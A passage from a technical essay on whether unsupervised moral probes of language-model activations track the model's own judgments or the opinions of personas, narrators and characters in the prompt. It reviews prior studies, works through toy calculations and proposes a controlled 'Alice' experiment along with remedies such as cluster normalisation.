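where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the cosines between the voice direction and three perpendicular axes of the subspace. An overlap of 1 would mean that the direction lies entirely inside the subspace. The result was 0.51. Of random directions with the same overall statistics as the chat model's activations, 95 per cent have an overlap below about 0.27.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn and measured its overlap with the other two. In the chat model, these overlaps ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. The voice direction's overlap was therefore close to that of a moral direction, although the comparison slightly favors the voice direction because it could overlap with three dimensions and each moral direction with only two.

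The two measures are compatible. Three cosines of 0.085 would give an overlap of only 0.15, so the extra dimensions can't explain the difference. It more likely arises because the subspace and the foundation directions come from different texts. Fables and first-person confessions have a distinctive tone, and some of it may remain after subtracting the neutral texts. If so, whether a "moral direction" overlaps with a voice depends on the moral texts used to derive it.

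This overlap could shift a moral reading when only the voice changes, but it can't explain the partisan results. The voice is the same whichever action is under discussion, so it should shift all the readings the same way, whereas the conservative persona raised some and lowered others. A direction for the assistant's voice also doesn't indicate what the assistant approves of.

### Disputed claims and settled ones

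Kozlowski and colleagues found that readings changed sides when they prompted a model to play someone with different opinions, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that readings hardly moved under similar prompts. One difference is that people still argue about gun ownership but not about the aether. A model's representation of settled questions may stay firm while its representation of open questions depends on the persona.

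The partisan experiment partly supports this, since readings for disputed claims moved while those for everyday claims did not, with the same probes and prompts. But the partisans also didn't disagree with the everyday claims. The aether is a better test because the question is settled and the character disagrees with the accepted answer, and there the reading did not change. The chakra conversation is contrary evidence, because its readings reversed even though Lampinen and colleagues chose it for having questions with fairly clear answers. In that conversation, though, the model had already made the strange claims itself over several turns, whereas a system prompt for Darwin only describes who Darwin is.

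The truth probes of Kozlowski and colleagues also moved under a persona, which counts against a second possibility, that factual readings resist a persona because they depend on the state of the world, while moral readings don't. Under the conservative persona, the median probability that a disputed liberal claim was true fell well below 50 per cent with all three probes. The conservative moral stances did shift more clearly than the conservative factual claims, but the two sets differed in more than subject matter, since the factual set included denials of climate change and the moral set included choices that many people accept.

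The table shows how the readings responded to a role in each combination:

| Type of claim | Settled, and the persona agrees | Settled, but the persona disagrees | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Mostly steady (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Mostly steady after a prompt (Sturgeon and colleagues), reversed in a long role-play (Lampinen and colleagues) | Moved (Kozlowski and colleagues) |
| Moral | Steady (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Not tested | Moved (Kozlowski and colleagues) |

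The most informative untested case is a model playing an eighteenth-century defender of slavery, who rejects a moral claim that is now as settled as the non-existence of the aether. If the moral reading stayed the same while the model played this character, moral readings would look much like factual ones. If it reversed, that would suggest that a claim being settled keeps factual readings stable but not moral ones.

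### The token and the scale

The studies also took their readings in different places. Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to reply, and Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement itself. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives a reason to expect different results from the two. Just before a model answers, its activations vary along remarkably few directions. The measure is the participation ratio,

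$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the perpendicular directions that PCA finds. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is $10^2/10 = 10$. If it is all in one direction, the ratio is 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was about 10 at the token before the answer and 97 at the last token of the text.

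In such a narrow channel, the model's upcoming reply could easily crowd out its other judgments. The probes of Kozlowski and colleagues were about 99 per cent accurate there, so some moral information does get through, but it may be little more than the verdict the model is about to give. A reading taken at the end of the statement would be less affected by the upcoming reply.

When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt instead of using only the last one, the differences between the two personas' scales shrank by about half, from 0.099 to 0.048 in cosine similarity. The pattern of differences stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95. The choice of tokens therefore affects the size of the change, but the change is not limited to the last token. They made this comparison for word scales such as bad–good, but not for the moral probes.

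Part of the disagreement could also come from the units. Suppose everyday acceptable actions average 10 on a moral probe's raw scale and unacceptable ones average −10, and a persona moves a disputed action from −2 to 2. The sigmoid turns this into a rise from 12 to 88 per cent, which looks like a complete reversal. On the calibrated scale, the action goes from 0.4 to 0.6, a lift of 0.2. If the everyday actions had averaged 4 and −4, the same move would give a lift of 0.5.

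For conservative stances, Kozlowski and colleagues' medians imply a move of 2 to 7 units on the raw scale, depending on the probe. Without the averages for everyday actions, we can't tell whether that is a large or small part of the distance from wrong to right. Disputed actions also tend to start nearer the middle than claims about the aether do, so a modest move is more likely to carry them past 50 per cent. No one has yet scored the same statements at both tokens and in both units, so neither explanation has been properly tested.

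### One moral direction or two?

This leaves open what happens to the model's usual verdict while it plays a character. The persona's verdict might replace it. The model would then have a single moral direction, on which gun ownership is acceptable for as long as the model plays a conservative. An unsupervised method that found this direction would not have made a mistake in its search, because there would be no other verdict to find.

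The two verdicts might instead exist side by side, as truth and endorsement seem to for the historical characters. An unsupervised search could then find either one, as with Alice, and would probably find the more salient. The fixed probes in these studies can't distinguish the two cases. A probe trained without a persona may follow the persona's verdict because no other verdict remains, or because that verdict's direction is closest to the probe's. To tell which, researchers would have to search inside a model playing a conservative for a second direction that still gives the verdicts the model gives without a persona.

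## How could one test whether a moral probe reports an opinion?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a character's view into moral contrast pairs and trained an unsupervised probe on them. A few come close. Sadiekh trained CCS on harmful and safe sentences, but the prompts did not mention anyone's opinion of them. Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to maths problems rather than moral ones. Kozlowski and colleagues had the model adopt moral opinions, but trained their probes on labels.

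In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added opinions to moral questions from ETHICS, but they measured the models' answers, not their activations. They told nine models that experts, or most people, favored one of the two answers. When the favored answer contradicted the reference label, the models gave up 37.1 per cent of the answers that had matched the label. When it matched the label, they corrected 36.8 per cent of their other answers. On factual questions, the models followed good advice more often than bad (40.2 against 31.8 per cent).

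Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure without regard to its direction. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's first answer is unrelated to the label, pressure towards the label and pressure away from it are both just pressure against that first answer, so the model should follow them at similar rates. ETHICS need not be this hard, since GPT-4.1 reached 96 per cent on its everyday dilemmas in *ProMoral-Bench*. The way Kim and Flanigan turned the items into A/B questions may have broken the link between answers and labels. A test of moral probes should therefore first check that the probe works when nobody in the prompt has an opinion.

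The design below is a proposal. It adapts the Alice experiment of Farquhar and colleagues to moral statements.

### The statements and Alice's view

The test needs statements on which people widely agree, so that each has a clear reference label to compare with Alice's view. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, reports that keeping to uncontroversial topics was enough to make its examples generally unambiguous. The everyday actions used by Kozlowski and colleagues are another source. They come in matched pairs, which makes it easy to balance "Yes" and "No" labels.

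The model should also know the usual answer. For factual questions, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* checked this by asking the default assistant each question five times and discarding those on which it disagreed with the correct answer.

Each prompt states Alice's view and then asks the question, for example "Alice thinks it is wrong to return a lost wallet. Is it wrong to return a lost wallet?" In each contrast pair, one copy of the prompt ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A coin toss decides Alice's view, so it carries no information about the label. Minor matters work best, because if Alice approved of torture, the model might treat the text as a horror story, while objecting to returning a wallet only makes her seem odd.

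Researchers would fit CCS and PCA to one set of prompts and score the probes on 400 new prompts, with and without Alice's view. As in the original experiments, they should run CCS from many random starts and report every run. Probes with random weights would provide a floor for the scores, and a supervised probe, also scored on new statements, would provide a ceiling.

### Two scores for 400 statements

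Suppose Alice agrees with the label on exactly 200 of the 400 statements. A probe matches her view on 380 of them (95 per cent) and the label on 206 (51.5 per cent). Where Alice and the label agree, the probe matches both or neither. Where they disagree, it matches exactly one. Let $a$ be the number of matches where they agree, and $d$ the number of times the probe sides with Alice where they disagree. Then

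$$a + d = 380, \qquad a + (200 - d) = 206$$

which gives $a = 193$ and $d = 187$.

| | Alice agrees with the label | Alice disagrees with the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Probe matches Alice | 193 | 187 | 380 |
| Probe matches the label | 193 | 13 | 206 |

Guessing gives 200 matches out of 400 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.25} = 10$. The probe's 206 matches with the labels are well within chance, so a researcher who checked only the labels would think the probe had learned nothing. Its 380 matches with Alice are 18 standard deviations above the average.

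### When the opinion and the label usually agree

Outside an experiment, most characters share most everyday moral judgments. Suppose Alice's opinion matches the label on 360 of the 400 statements. A probe that reports only her opinion then scores 90 per cent against the label, as does a probe that tracks the label but makes random errors on one statement in ten. Only the 40 disagreement items, where her opinion differs from the label, distinguish the two probes. The first probe matches the label on none of them, and the second on about 36.

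Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) scored factual probes this way in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. For part of their analysis, they used only the questions on which Alice and Bob gave different answers. An AUROC of 1 meant the probe ranked the answers as Alice would, and 0 meant it ranked them as Bob would.

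They also found that an unsupervised probe's results depend on which prompts it is trained on. When they trained CCS only on easy questions in Alice's prompts, it closed 54 per cent of the gap between a probe for Bob's answers and a probe for the correct ones, measured on hard questions in Bob's prompts, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the prompts. For a PCA method, the figures were 54 and 36 per cent. A moral test should therefore include probes trained both with and without the opinions in the prompt, since ordinary moral text contains opinions.

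Forty items give only a rough measurement. If a probe matches the label on a proportion $p$ of $n$ disagreement items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 20 matches out of 40, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/40} \approx 0.079$, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 65 per cent. A probe would need at least 27 matches, or at most 13, to differ from a coin toss at the 5 per cent level. Reducing the margin to 5 points on either side takes about 384 disagreement items. That requires about 3,840 statements if Alice disagrees with a tenth of the labels, or 768 if a coin toss decides her view. More random starts don't reduce the margin, because every probe is scored on the same 40 items.

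Wrong labels are also concentrated among the disagreement items. Suppose 8 of the 400 labels are wrong and Alice is right about all 8 statements. Those labels make up 2 per cent of the whole set but 20 per cent of the 40 disagreement items, on which the test depends. Someone who has not seen the probe's answers should recheck the labels on those 40 items.

### Stating a view each time or describing Alice once

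Researchers could instead describe Alice's outlook in a paragraph at the top of every prompt and never state her view on the question. This is closer to how a novel conveys a character's opinions, but a constant persona affects the probe differently from a view stated for each item.

Text that is the same in every prompt adds about the same amount to every activation, and normalisation subtracts it. The description of Alice still affects particular statements, such as those where she would reject the usual answer. By contrast, a view stated for each item changes from prompt to prompt, and the final "Yes" or "No" can explicitly match or contradict it.

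With a constant persona, a coin toss can't decide Alice's view on each statement, because her outlook does. Her views will usually correlate with the labels, and this changes what an unsupervised method finds. Suppose the difference between the two activations in each pair has two perpendicular parts. One has strength 1 and a sign that follows the label, and the other has strength 1.1 and a sign that follows Alice. If her views are random, the parts are uncorrelated and PCA picks hers, because it is larger. If she agrees with the label on 360 of the 400 statements, the correlation is $(360 - 40)/400 = 0.8$, and PCA finds a blend with weights of about 0.66 for the label and 0.75 for Alice. The size of the probe's score is then

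$$0.66 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 1.1 \approx 1.49$$

where Alice and the label agree, and

$$0.75 \times 1.1 - 0.66 \times 1 \approx 0.16$$

in Alice's favor where they disagree. The probe sides with her on all 40 disagreement items, but by such a small margin that a little noise could reverse many of them. For a constant persona, researchers should therefore report how large the scores on these items are, and not just which side they fall on.

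Researchers should also test a description of Alice separately from an instruction to answer as Alice. The role-play experiments suggest that playing a character can change a model's probe readings more than reading about one does.

### Implied traits, narrators, authors and audiences

The anti-capitalist Alice of Farquhar and colleagues is a good starting point for a test of implied opinions, but the moral version should leave out her sample answers and the final line about what she says. One description could present Alice as kind but convinced that honesty is for fools, and another as honest but contemptuous of loyalty. The question is then whether it is wrong to lie about being sick to get out of a shift. The first Alice would see nothing wrong with it, and the second would object. Researchers can toss a coin to choose the description for each prompt, which makes her view random again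 without stating it.

Two narrators could report the same events, one conveying approval and the other disapproval through the way they tell the story. Disapproval tends to sound unpleasant, so some narrators should approve in a gloomy tone or condemn in a cheerful one. Otherwise, a probe that detects only sentiment would seem to detect the narrator's opinion.

Researchers could vary the author's view by keeping the narrator's words and changing the frame. For example, the same boast about reading a friend's diary could appear in a sincere memoir or in a satire on nosy people. They could vary the audience's view by addressing the same letter to a club for parents who read their children's messages or to a privacy campaign. The letter should make the writer's own view clear, so that it stays fixed when the readers change.

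Someone has to check that readers notice the characters' opinions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models represent people's motives, provides a precedent. The researchers gave each event four different motives, kept the background identical, and had five language models screen the texts. They also checked that their probe responded to both stated and implied motives and did not depend on a single word or frame. For moral opinions, human readers would be safer judges, because a language model may miss the same irony that the model under test misses.

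One set of 400 prompts could test whether a probe reports the opinion of a character, a narrator or an audience. Separate coin tosses would decide the three views, giving 16 combinations of views and label, with an average of 25 prompts each. A probe that tracks the narrator's view would match it on nearly every prompt and match each of the other two views on about half. A probe that tracks the majority view would match each of the three on about 75 per cent of prompts, which would suggest that it detects the general mood of the text rather than one person's opinion.

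### Controls for word matching

In the original Alice experiment, a probe could have succeeded by comparing the word Alice used with the final word. Paraphrasing her opinion makes this harder. For example, "Alice would never speak again to anyone who did that" contains neither "yes" nor "wrong". A probe could still learn to pair any disapproving sentence with "Yes", so half of the questions should ask whether the act is acceptable rather than wrong. Alice's disapproval corresponds to "No" on those questions, so a probe that always pairs disapproval with "Yes" would match her view only half the time.

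Alice could also give an opinion on a different question, such as that it is wrong to leave a gate open, before the model is asked about reading a diary. If the probe's answers about the diary match her verdict on the gate 380 times out of 400, it is matching words or tone. If they match about 200 times, while the same probe still follows her opinions about the diary, word matching alone can't explain the main result.

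In another version, Alice and Bob both comment on the diary and always disagree. Every prompt then contains the wording of both views, so the probe can't follow one person just by checking which words are present. Its matches with Alice and with Bob must add up to 400. If it matches each of them 200 times, it may be following whoever spoke last, so researchers should vary the order and also count how often the probe matches the last speaker.

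Sadiekh replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt" to test whether the results depended on real negation. In the larger models, the contradiction index differed by 0.07 on average between two wordings of the pairs, but by 0.32 between sentences with "not" and sentences with "ttt". A similar control would suit this experiment, since "Alice ttt it is wrong" keeps Alice's name and the verdict but removes the belief. If a probe still followed the verdict in that sentence, it would not be tracking what Alice thinks.

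### Choosing which end means "wrong"

CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "wrong", and a careless choice can hide the fact that a probe reports an opinion. In the case with 40 disagreement items, a probe that reports only Alice's opinion matches the label on none of them. If the researcher chooses the end that gives the higher accuracy on those items, the probe scores 40 out of 40 and looks like a perfect probe for morality. Random answers would also average about 56 per cent if the researcher chose the end this way.

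The remedy is to choose the end using separate statements on which all the opinion holders agree with the label. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar when they used only the topics that Alice answered correctly. The choice is easy for the probe that matched both Alice and the label on 193 of 200 such statements, since the opposite end would match on only 7. This method favors neither explanation, because a probe for the label and a probe for Alice's view would get the same end. A probe that scores about 50 per cent even on these statements has found neither the label nor Alice's view, and researchers should report that.

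Burns and colleagues sketched a way to use joint statements to choose, without labels, which end of a probe's scale means "accepted". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. This could identify the "accepted" end, but not who accepts the claims, because a character's opinions normally follow the same logic. If Alice rejects one of two claims, she will normally also reject the two joined by "and".

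### Reading the results

The table gives invented scores for four possible outcomes when a coin toss decides Alice's view.

| Label score without Alice | Label score with Alice | Match with Alice's view | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51.5% | 95% | The probe reports her opinion |
| 90% | 89% | 51% | The probe ignores her opinion |
| 90% | 55% | 55% | Her opinion disrupts the probe, which reports neither |
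| 52% | 51% | 95% | The probe finds her opinion but never worked on the labels |

The first outcome would be strong evidence of the failure if it persisted under the word-matching controls and a supervised probe could still recover the label from the same activations. In the last case, the probe never had a moral reading for her opinion to displace.

Researchers should apply the table to each run rather than to the average across runs. If half of the CCS runs match Alice on 95 per cent of the statements and the other half match her on 50 per cent, the average is 72.5 per cent, even though no run has that rate.

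Even the first outcome has two other explanations. The model may treat Alice's opinion as evidence and change its own verdict. To test this, some prompts could describe her as having terrible judgment. If the probe follows her just as closely, the model is probably not weighing her opinion as evidence. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting the word the model is about to produce. To test this, researchers could look at the disagreement items on which the model still gives the usual answer. If the probe reports Alice's view there, it is not simply detecting that word.

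The second outcome would be evidence against the failure, especially if it held in several models and for implied opinions. A probe that passes only with stated opinions could still follow a narrator's implied opinion. A chance-level match with the audience's view would not mean that the model ignores its audience. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* gives a similar caution about motives. A reading near zero means that there is no linear signal along that particular direction, but the model may hold the information elsewhere.

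### When the label is also an opinion

A probe that ignores Alice and matches the label may still be reporting an opinion, because the labels come from people. *ProMoral-Bench* describes its tests as measuring agreement with dataset labels, "not internal moral grounding". In the proposed experiment, one person's opinion competes with an opinion that many people share.

Researchers can also treat the majority as an opinion holder, as Kim and Flanigan did when they told models what most people favored. Suppose a random half of the prompts state that most people think it is fine to read a friend's diary. If the probe still classifies reading the diary as wrong in those prompts, it isn't tracking the majority opinion described there. It could still be tracking the majority opinion among the people who wrote the training text, which changing the prompt can't alter.

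Researchers can separate Alice's opinion from the label because they choose what Alice thinks. They can't choose whether reading a diary is in fact wrong, so to separate moral correctness from the raters' shared opinion, they would need statements that the raters got wrong. To identify those statements, they would already have to know the moral answers that the probe was meant to find.

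## Can a probe be made to ignore the opinion?

If a moral probe tracks Alice's view, researchers could remove that view from the activations before fitting the probe, or choose training texts where tracking it doesn't help the probe fit the data. Canavan and colleagues found that ensembles of probes and easy labelled data helped on only some datasets. Some other remedies work only if researchers already know what the distractor is, and others need people to label moral statements, which unsupervised probing is meant to avoid.

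### Normalising within groups

Ordinary normalisation leaves agreement with Alice in place, because she accepts some of the "Yes" texts and rejects others. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes cluster normalisation, which sorts the contrast pairs into groups first:

1. For each pair, average the activations of the "Yes" text and the "No" text.
2. Group the pairs whose averages lie close together. The researchers used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many groups there are.
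3. Within each group, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Fit CCS or PCA to the normalised activations from all the groups together.

As a toy example, suppose the first entry of an activation is 3 if the final word matches Alice's view and −3 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. These are the "Yes" texts for four questions of the form "Is it wrong to ...?":

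| Alice's view | Label | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Wrong | Not wrong | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Not wrong | Wrong | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

Ordinary normalisation changes nothing here, because both entries already average zero over the four texts. PCA would pick out the first entry, which varies more, so the probe would track Alice's view. But if the first two questions form one group and the last two another, the first entry is the same for every "Yes" text in a group. Subtracting the group's average sets it to zero and leaves only the second entry, which tracks the truth.

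For this to work, the groups must differ in Alice's view but not in the correct answer, so the first step averages the two texts of each pair. The "No" text has the opposite values, so both entries cancel and the average keeps only what the two texts share, including the sentence in which Alice gives her opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes these averages contain no information about the correct answer. They think this holds in practice but may need further study.

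### How well does it work?

The researchers repeated two of the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on Mistral-7B, one with random words and one with Alice's stated opinion. The figures are percentages of film reviews classified correctly:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary | Within groups | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
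| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With the random words, the main direction of variation separated the two words before cluster normalisation and positive from negative reviews after it. The researchers used the groups only in training and normalised the test reviews in the ordinary way, since a useful probe should also work on texts outside the training groups.

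The results for Alice's opinion are less convincing. PCA gained only one point. CCS gained 21, but few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B had followed Alice, so most of the gain must have come from probes that were near chance for some other reason. Across six models, the improvement was smaller for her opinion than for the random words. On Phi-2, the probes got worse, perhaps because that model is less capable.

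Cluster normalisation barely changed the results with the professor and literal prompts. The researchers explain that those prompts change the representation of knowledge itself, rather than adding a distractor that can be removed. They say their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. They also couldn't test it on implied opinions, because Alice's dislike of the word "company" hadn't affected the ordinary probes.

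The method didn't help with the professor's opinions in Canavan and colleagues' maths problems, possibly because the professor names a different number in each problem. Alice always said "positive" or "negative", so the reviews in each group shared a word, but the problems where the professor favors the first solution don't.

### What grouping does to moral labels

In the film experiment, Alice was right half the time, so each group contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But characters in ordinary moral texts usually agree with the label, so removing their views also removes much of the information about the label.

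Code the label as +1 for "wrong" and −1 for "not wrong", with equal numbers of each, so that its variance is 1. Suppose Alice's view matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Among the acts she disapproves of, 90 per cent have the label +1 and 10 per cent have −1, which gives an average of 0.8. The variance within this group is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36 = 4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$$

The group she approves of has an average of −0.8 and the same variance. Normalising within the groups therefore leaves 36 per cent of the label's original variance. In general, if she matches the label with probability $p$, the remaining share is $4p(1-p)$, which is 100 per cent at $p = 0.5$ and 4 per cent at $p = 0.99$. The method also rescales the activations, but this enlarges any noise along with the label.

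Most of the label's remaining variance comes from the statements on which Alice and the label disagree. Where she rightly disapproves, the label's value falls from 1 to 0.2. Where she wrongly disapproves, it goes from −1 to −1.8. The disagreements are a tenth of the statements but account for $0.1 \times 1.8^2 = 0.324$ of the 0.36, or 90 per cent. Removing her view may still be worthwhile, since it eliminates all of that view's variance and only 64 per cent of the label's. It succeeds if no other distractor is stronger than the weakened label.

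HDBSCAN may also form the wrong groups, because it isn't designed to detect opinions and could just as easily group the pairs by topic. If one group contains questions about stealing and 95 per cent of the answers are "wrong", normalising within it leaves only $4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 19$ per cent of the label's variance. The assumption about the averages is also doubtful for moral questions, because the average for a pair about stealing still reflects how bad stealing sounds, which is a strong clue to the label. Matching each misdeed with a similar but harmless act would balance the topics, but someone would have to judge which acts are harmless.

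Stories that only imply a character's opinion may not form a group based on that opinion. In one story, Maya shrugs and turns another page of the diary. In another, a man hums as he steams open his neighbour's letters. Both characters approve of what they are doing, but the texts have little else in common, and their averages may be no closer to each other than to those of stories whose characters disapprove. Researchers could form the groups by hand, but they would have to know whose opinion to look for and read every story to find it.

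The researchers note that, even with correct groups, their method removes combinations of the distractor with the answer word but not combinations of the distractor with truth. A probe could therefore answer "Yes" whenever Alice is right and "No" whenever she is wrong, which would give no useful information about the act itself.

Cluster normalisation can work without moral labels or prior knowledge of the distractor. But researchers who lack both can't easily tell whether it has removed the opinion, the moral label or neither.

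### Learning from a truthful speaker

Another remedy is to fit the probe on prompts without the distractor and hope that it still works on prompts that include it. Mallen and colleagues tested this for facts with their "quirky" models, in which Alice is a reliable speaker and Bob makes systematic errors.

They fine-tuned each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 kinds of question, which gave 96 quirky models. Bob's errors follow rules. For example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He thinks the capital of a region is its largest city, and that a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

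Mallen and colleagues then fitted probes to Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured how far each probe got from the performance of a probe for Bob's answers towards that of a probe for the correct ones:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. CCS and PCA each recovered 66 per cent without using labels to find their directions. In a harder test, with probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75 per cent, well ahead of the two unsupervised methods.

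So probes could still recover the correct answer while the model was giving Bob's wrong one, most clearly in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed what the model was about to say. Probes trained on Bob's answers in his prompts also did not simply follow the model's output in Alice's prompts. The activations therefore seem to contain both sets of answers at once for these facts.

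The unsupervised methods did much worse when they learned from both characters' prompts, which would be necessary if nobody knew which speaker to trust. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with two other models, Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B. On Bob's hard questions, the AUROC of CCS fell close to chance, from 0.71 to 0.54 on Mamba and from 0.70 to 0.54 on BTLM. The AUROC of PCA barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69 on Mamba and from 0.68 to 0.66 on BTLM. Mixed speakers may therefore affect PCA less than CCS in some models, but the reason is unclear.

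Varied prompt wording also made the probes less accurate. On Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced their single prompt format with ten or more formats in different styles. In the harder test, the share of the gap recovered fell from 67 per cent to slightly below zero for CCS and from 59 to 6 per cent for PCA. When every prompt instead ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52 per cent and PCA 64 per cent. A moral probe trained on stories would face at least as much variety, so researchers should probably end every story with the same question.

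Real characters may not behave like Bob, because each quirky model learned only two speakers, whose answers didn't have to compete for space with those of many others. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a model represents, in most contexts, what one particular celebrity knows. They also note that their fine-tuning didn't include texts like the contrast pairs, so results from those pairs should be read with some caution.

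### Who would be the moral Alice?

Anyone can check that Alice's answers to addition problems are right. A moral version would need a speaker whose moral answers are known to be right, and people don't agree on who that is.

Researchers could fine-tune a model to give the labels from ETHICS when the prompt names Alice, and to excuse anything done for a friend when it names Bob. A probe fitted to Alice's prompts might then recover her answers even on prompts that name Bob. That probe would successfully ignore Bob's opinion, but Alice's answers would still be the opinions of the people who wrote the labels, including their mistakes.

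The model's answers without any persona are no better as a standard. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged how much the narrator of a moral dilemma was to blame. GPT-4o blamed the narrator less without a persona than with any of the assigned ones, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed the narrator more. If the answers without a persona were neutral, we would not expect them to be harsher than the persona answers in some models and more lenient in others.

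Mallen and colleagues also used a trusted speaker for a more modest purpose, detecting when an answer should not be trusted. They recorded the probe's scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, and flagged any new prompt whose scores were unusually far from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, even though the detector was fitted without any examples from Bob. A moral detector might similarly flag stories in which someone's opinion affects the activations in an unusual way. But if its trusted texts came from people who accepted slavery, it would flag an early opponent of slavery as readily as a con artist.

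Researchers can use a trusted speaker without knowing what Bob believes, but they need to know which texts are free of his influence. For moral stories, that may mean checking each one for characters with opinions. A supervised probe also needs moral labels for the trusted texts. CCS and PCA need only a few labels, to choose which end of the scale means "wrong", but Alice's answers still have to be right for a reason other than that people labelled them so.

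### Training across many personas

Switching models is unlikely to solve the problem. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* compared 15 models, and the most susceptible model's moral answers varied only 1.6 times as much between personas as the least susceptible model's.

Finding one direction for "persona" and removing it would not be enough either. Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas change how a model's concepts relate to one another. Under the liberal persona, the direction from "individual" to "collective" had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the direction from "bad" to "good". Under the conservative persona, the two were nearly perpendicular. These differences affected the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the activations along one scale, ratings on other scales changed too, and the changes differed between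 personas roughly as the relations between the scales did.

Kozlowski and colleagues nevertheless leave open the possibility that a classifier could work well across contexts. The obvious way to build one would be to train a single probe on the same statements under many personas, so that it learns to rely on what stays the same across personas.

The closest evidence again concerns facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested probes under 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. In the main test, a true answer and a false one each came after the same persona's instructions, so the instructions did not indicate which was true. On Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes had AUROCs from 0.33 to 0.90, and a new probe reached 0.976.

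The new probe learned from simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, not from any of these personas. For some statements, the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still marked the correct answer as true. Separating truth from obedience in the training data was evidently enough, without a large collection of personas.

The researchers had to know the distractor and have correct labels, and they expect other distractors to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three distractors they tested, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when the answers appeared under the personas' instructions. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues trained a factual probe on opposite-day examples, but a longer role-play still reversed its readings. A moral version of this training would label "It is wrong to cheat an elderly customer" as true even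 when a con artist is speaking. This would teach the probe to ignore the con artist, but only by teaching it to follow the moral judgments of the people who supplied the labels.

Without labels, researchers could average each statement's activations over many personas, hoping that individual opinions cancel. But the average would still depend on how many personas hold each opinion. Suppose 18 of 20 personas think eating meat is fine and 2 think it is wrong. Counting approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, the average is $(18 - 2)/20 = 0.8$. Adding 16 personas who think it is wrong would lower the average to 0, even though the morality of eating meat hasn't changed.

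A claim may keep its score under every persona because it is correct, or only because all the personas share the same opinion. Adding personas who reject common opinions, such as a con artist or a slave owner, would make the test harder to pass. But with enough of them, no moral claim would have every persona's support, and researchers would have to decide which personas to believe. That decision would reintroduce human moral judgments, about people instead of acts.

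The constant part might even be convention. Nearly every persona would object to wearing a swimsuit to a funeral. Researchers could test whether a probe distinguishes this from theft by adding that the dead woman had asked her guests to come in swimsuits. Her request makes the swimsuits acceptable, but asking them to steal from the neighbours would not excuse the theft. This check could reveal that a probe tracks convention, but a probe that tracks shared opinion would pass, since most people draw the same distinction.

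*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) hypothesizes that probes aimed at a model's representation of the active persona may carry over to new contexts better than probes trained directly on the full activations. It also cites earlier work suggesting that models group personas by truthfulness. If models also group personas by whether they are decent or wicked, a probe could check which group would accept a claim. But a model learns who counts as decent from what people write, so the decent group's view could also amount to a shared opinion.

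### Would stricter consistency help?

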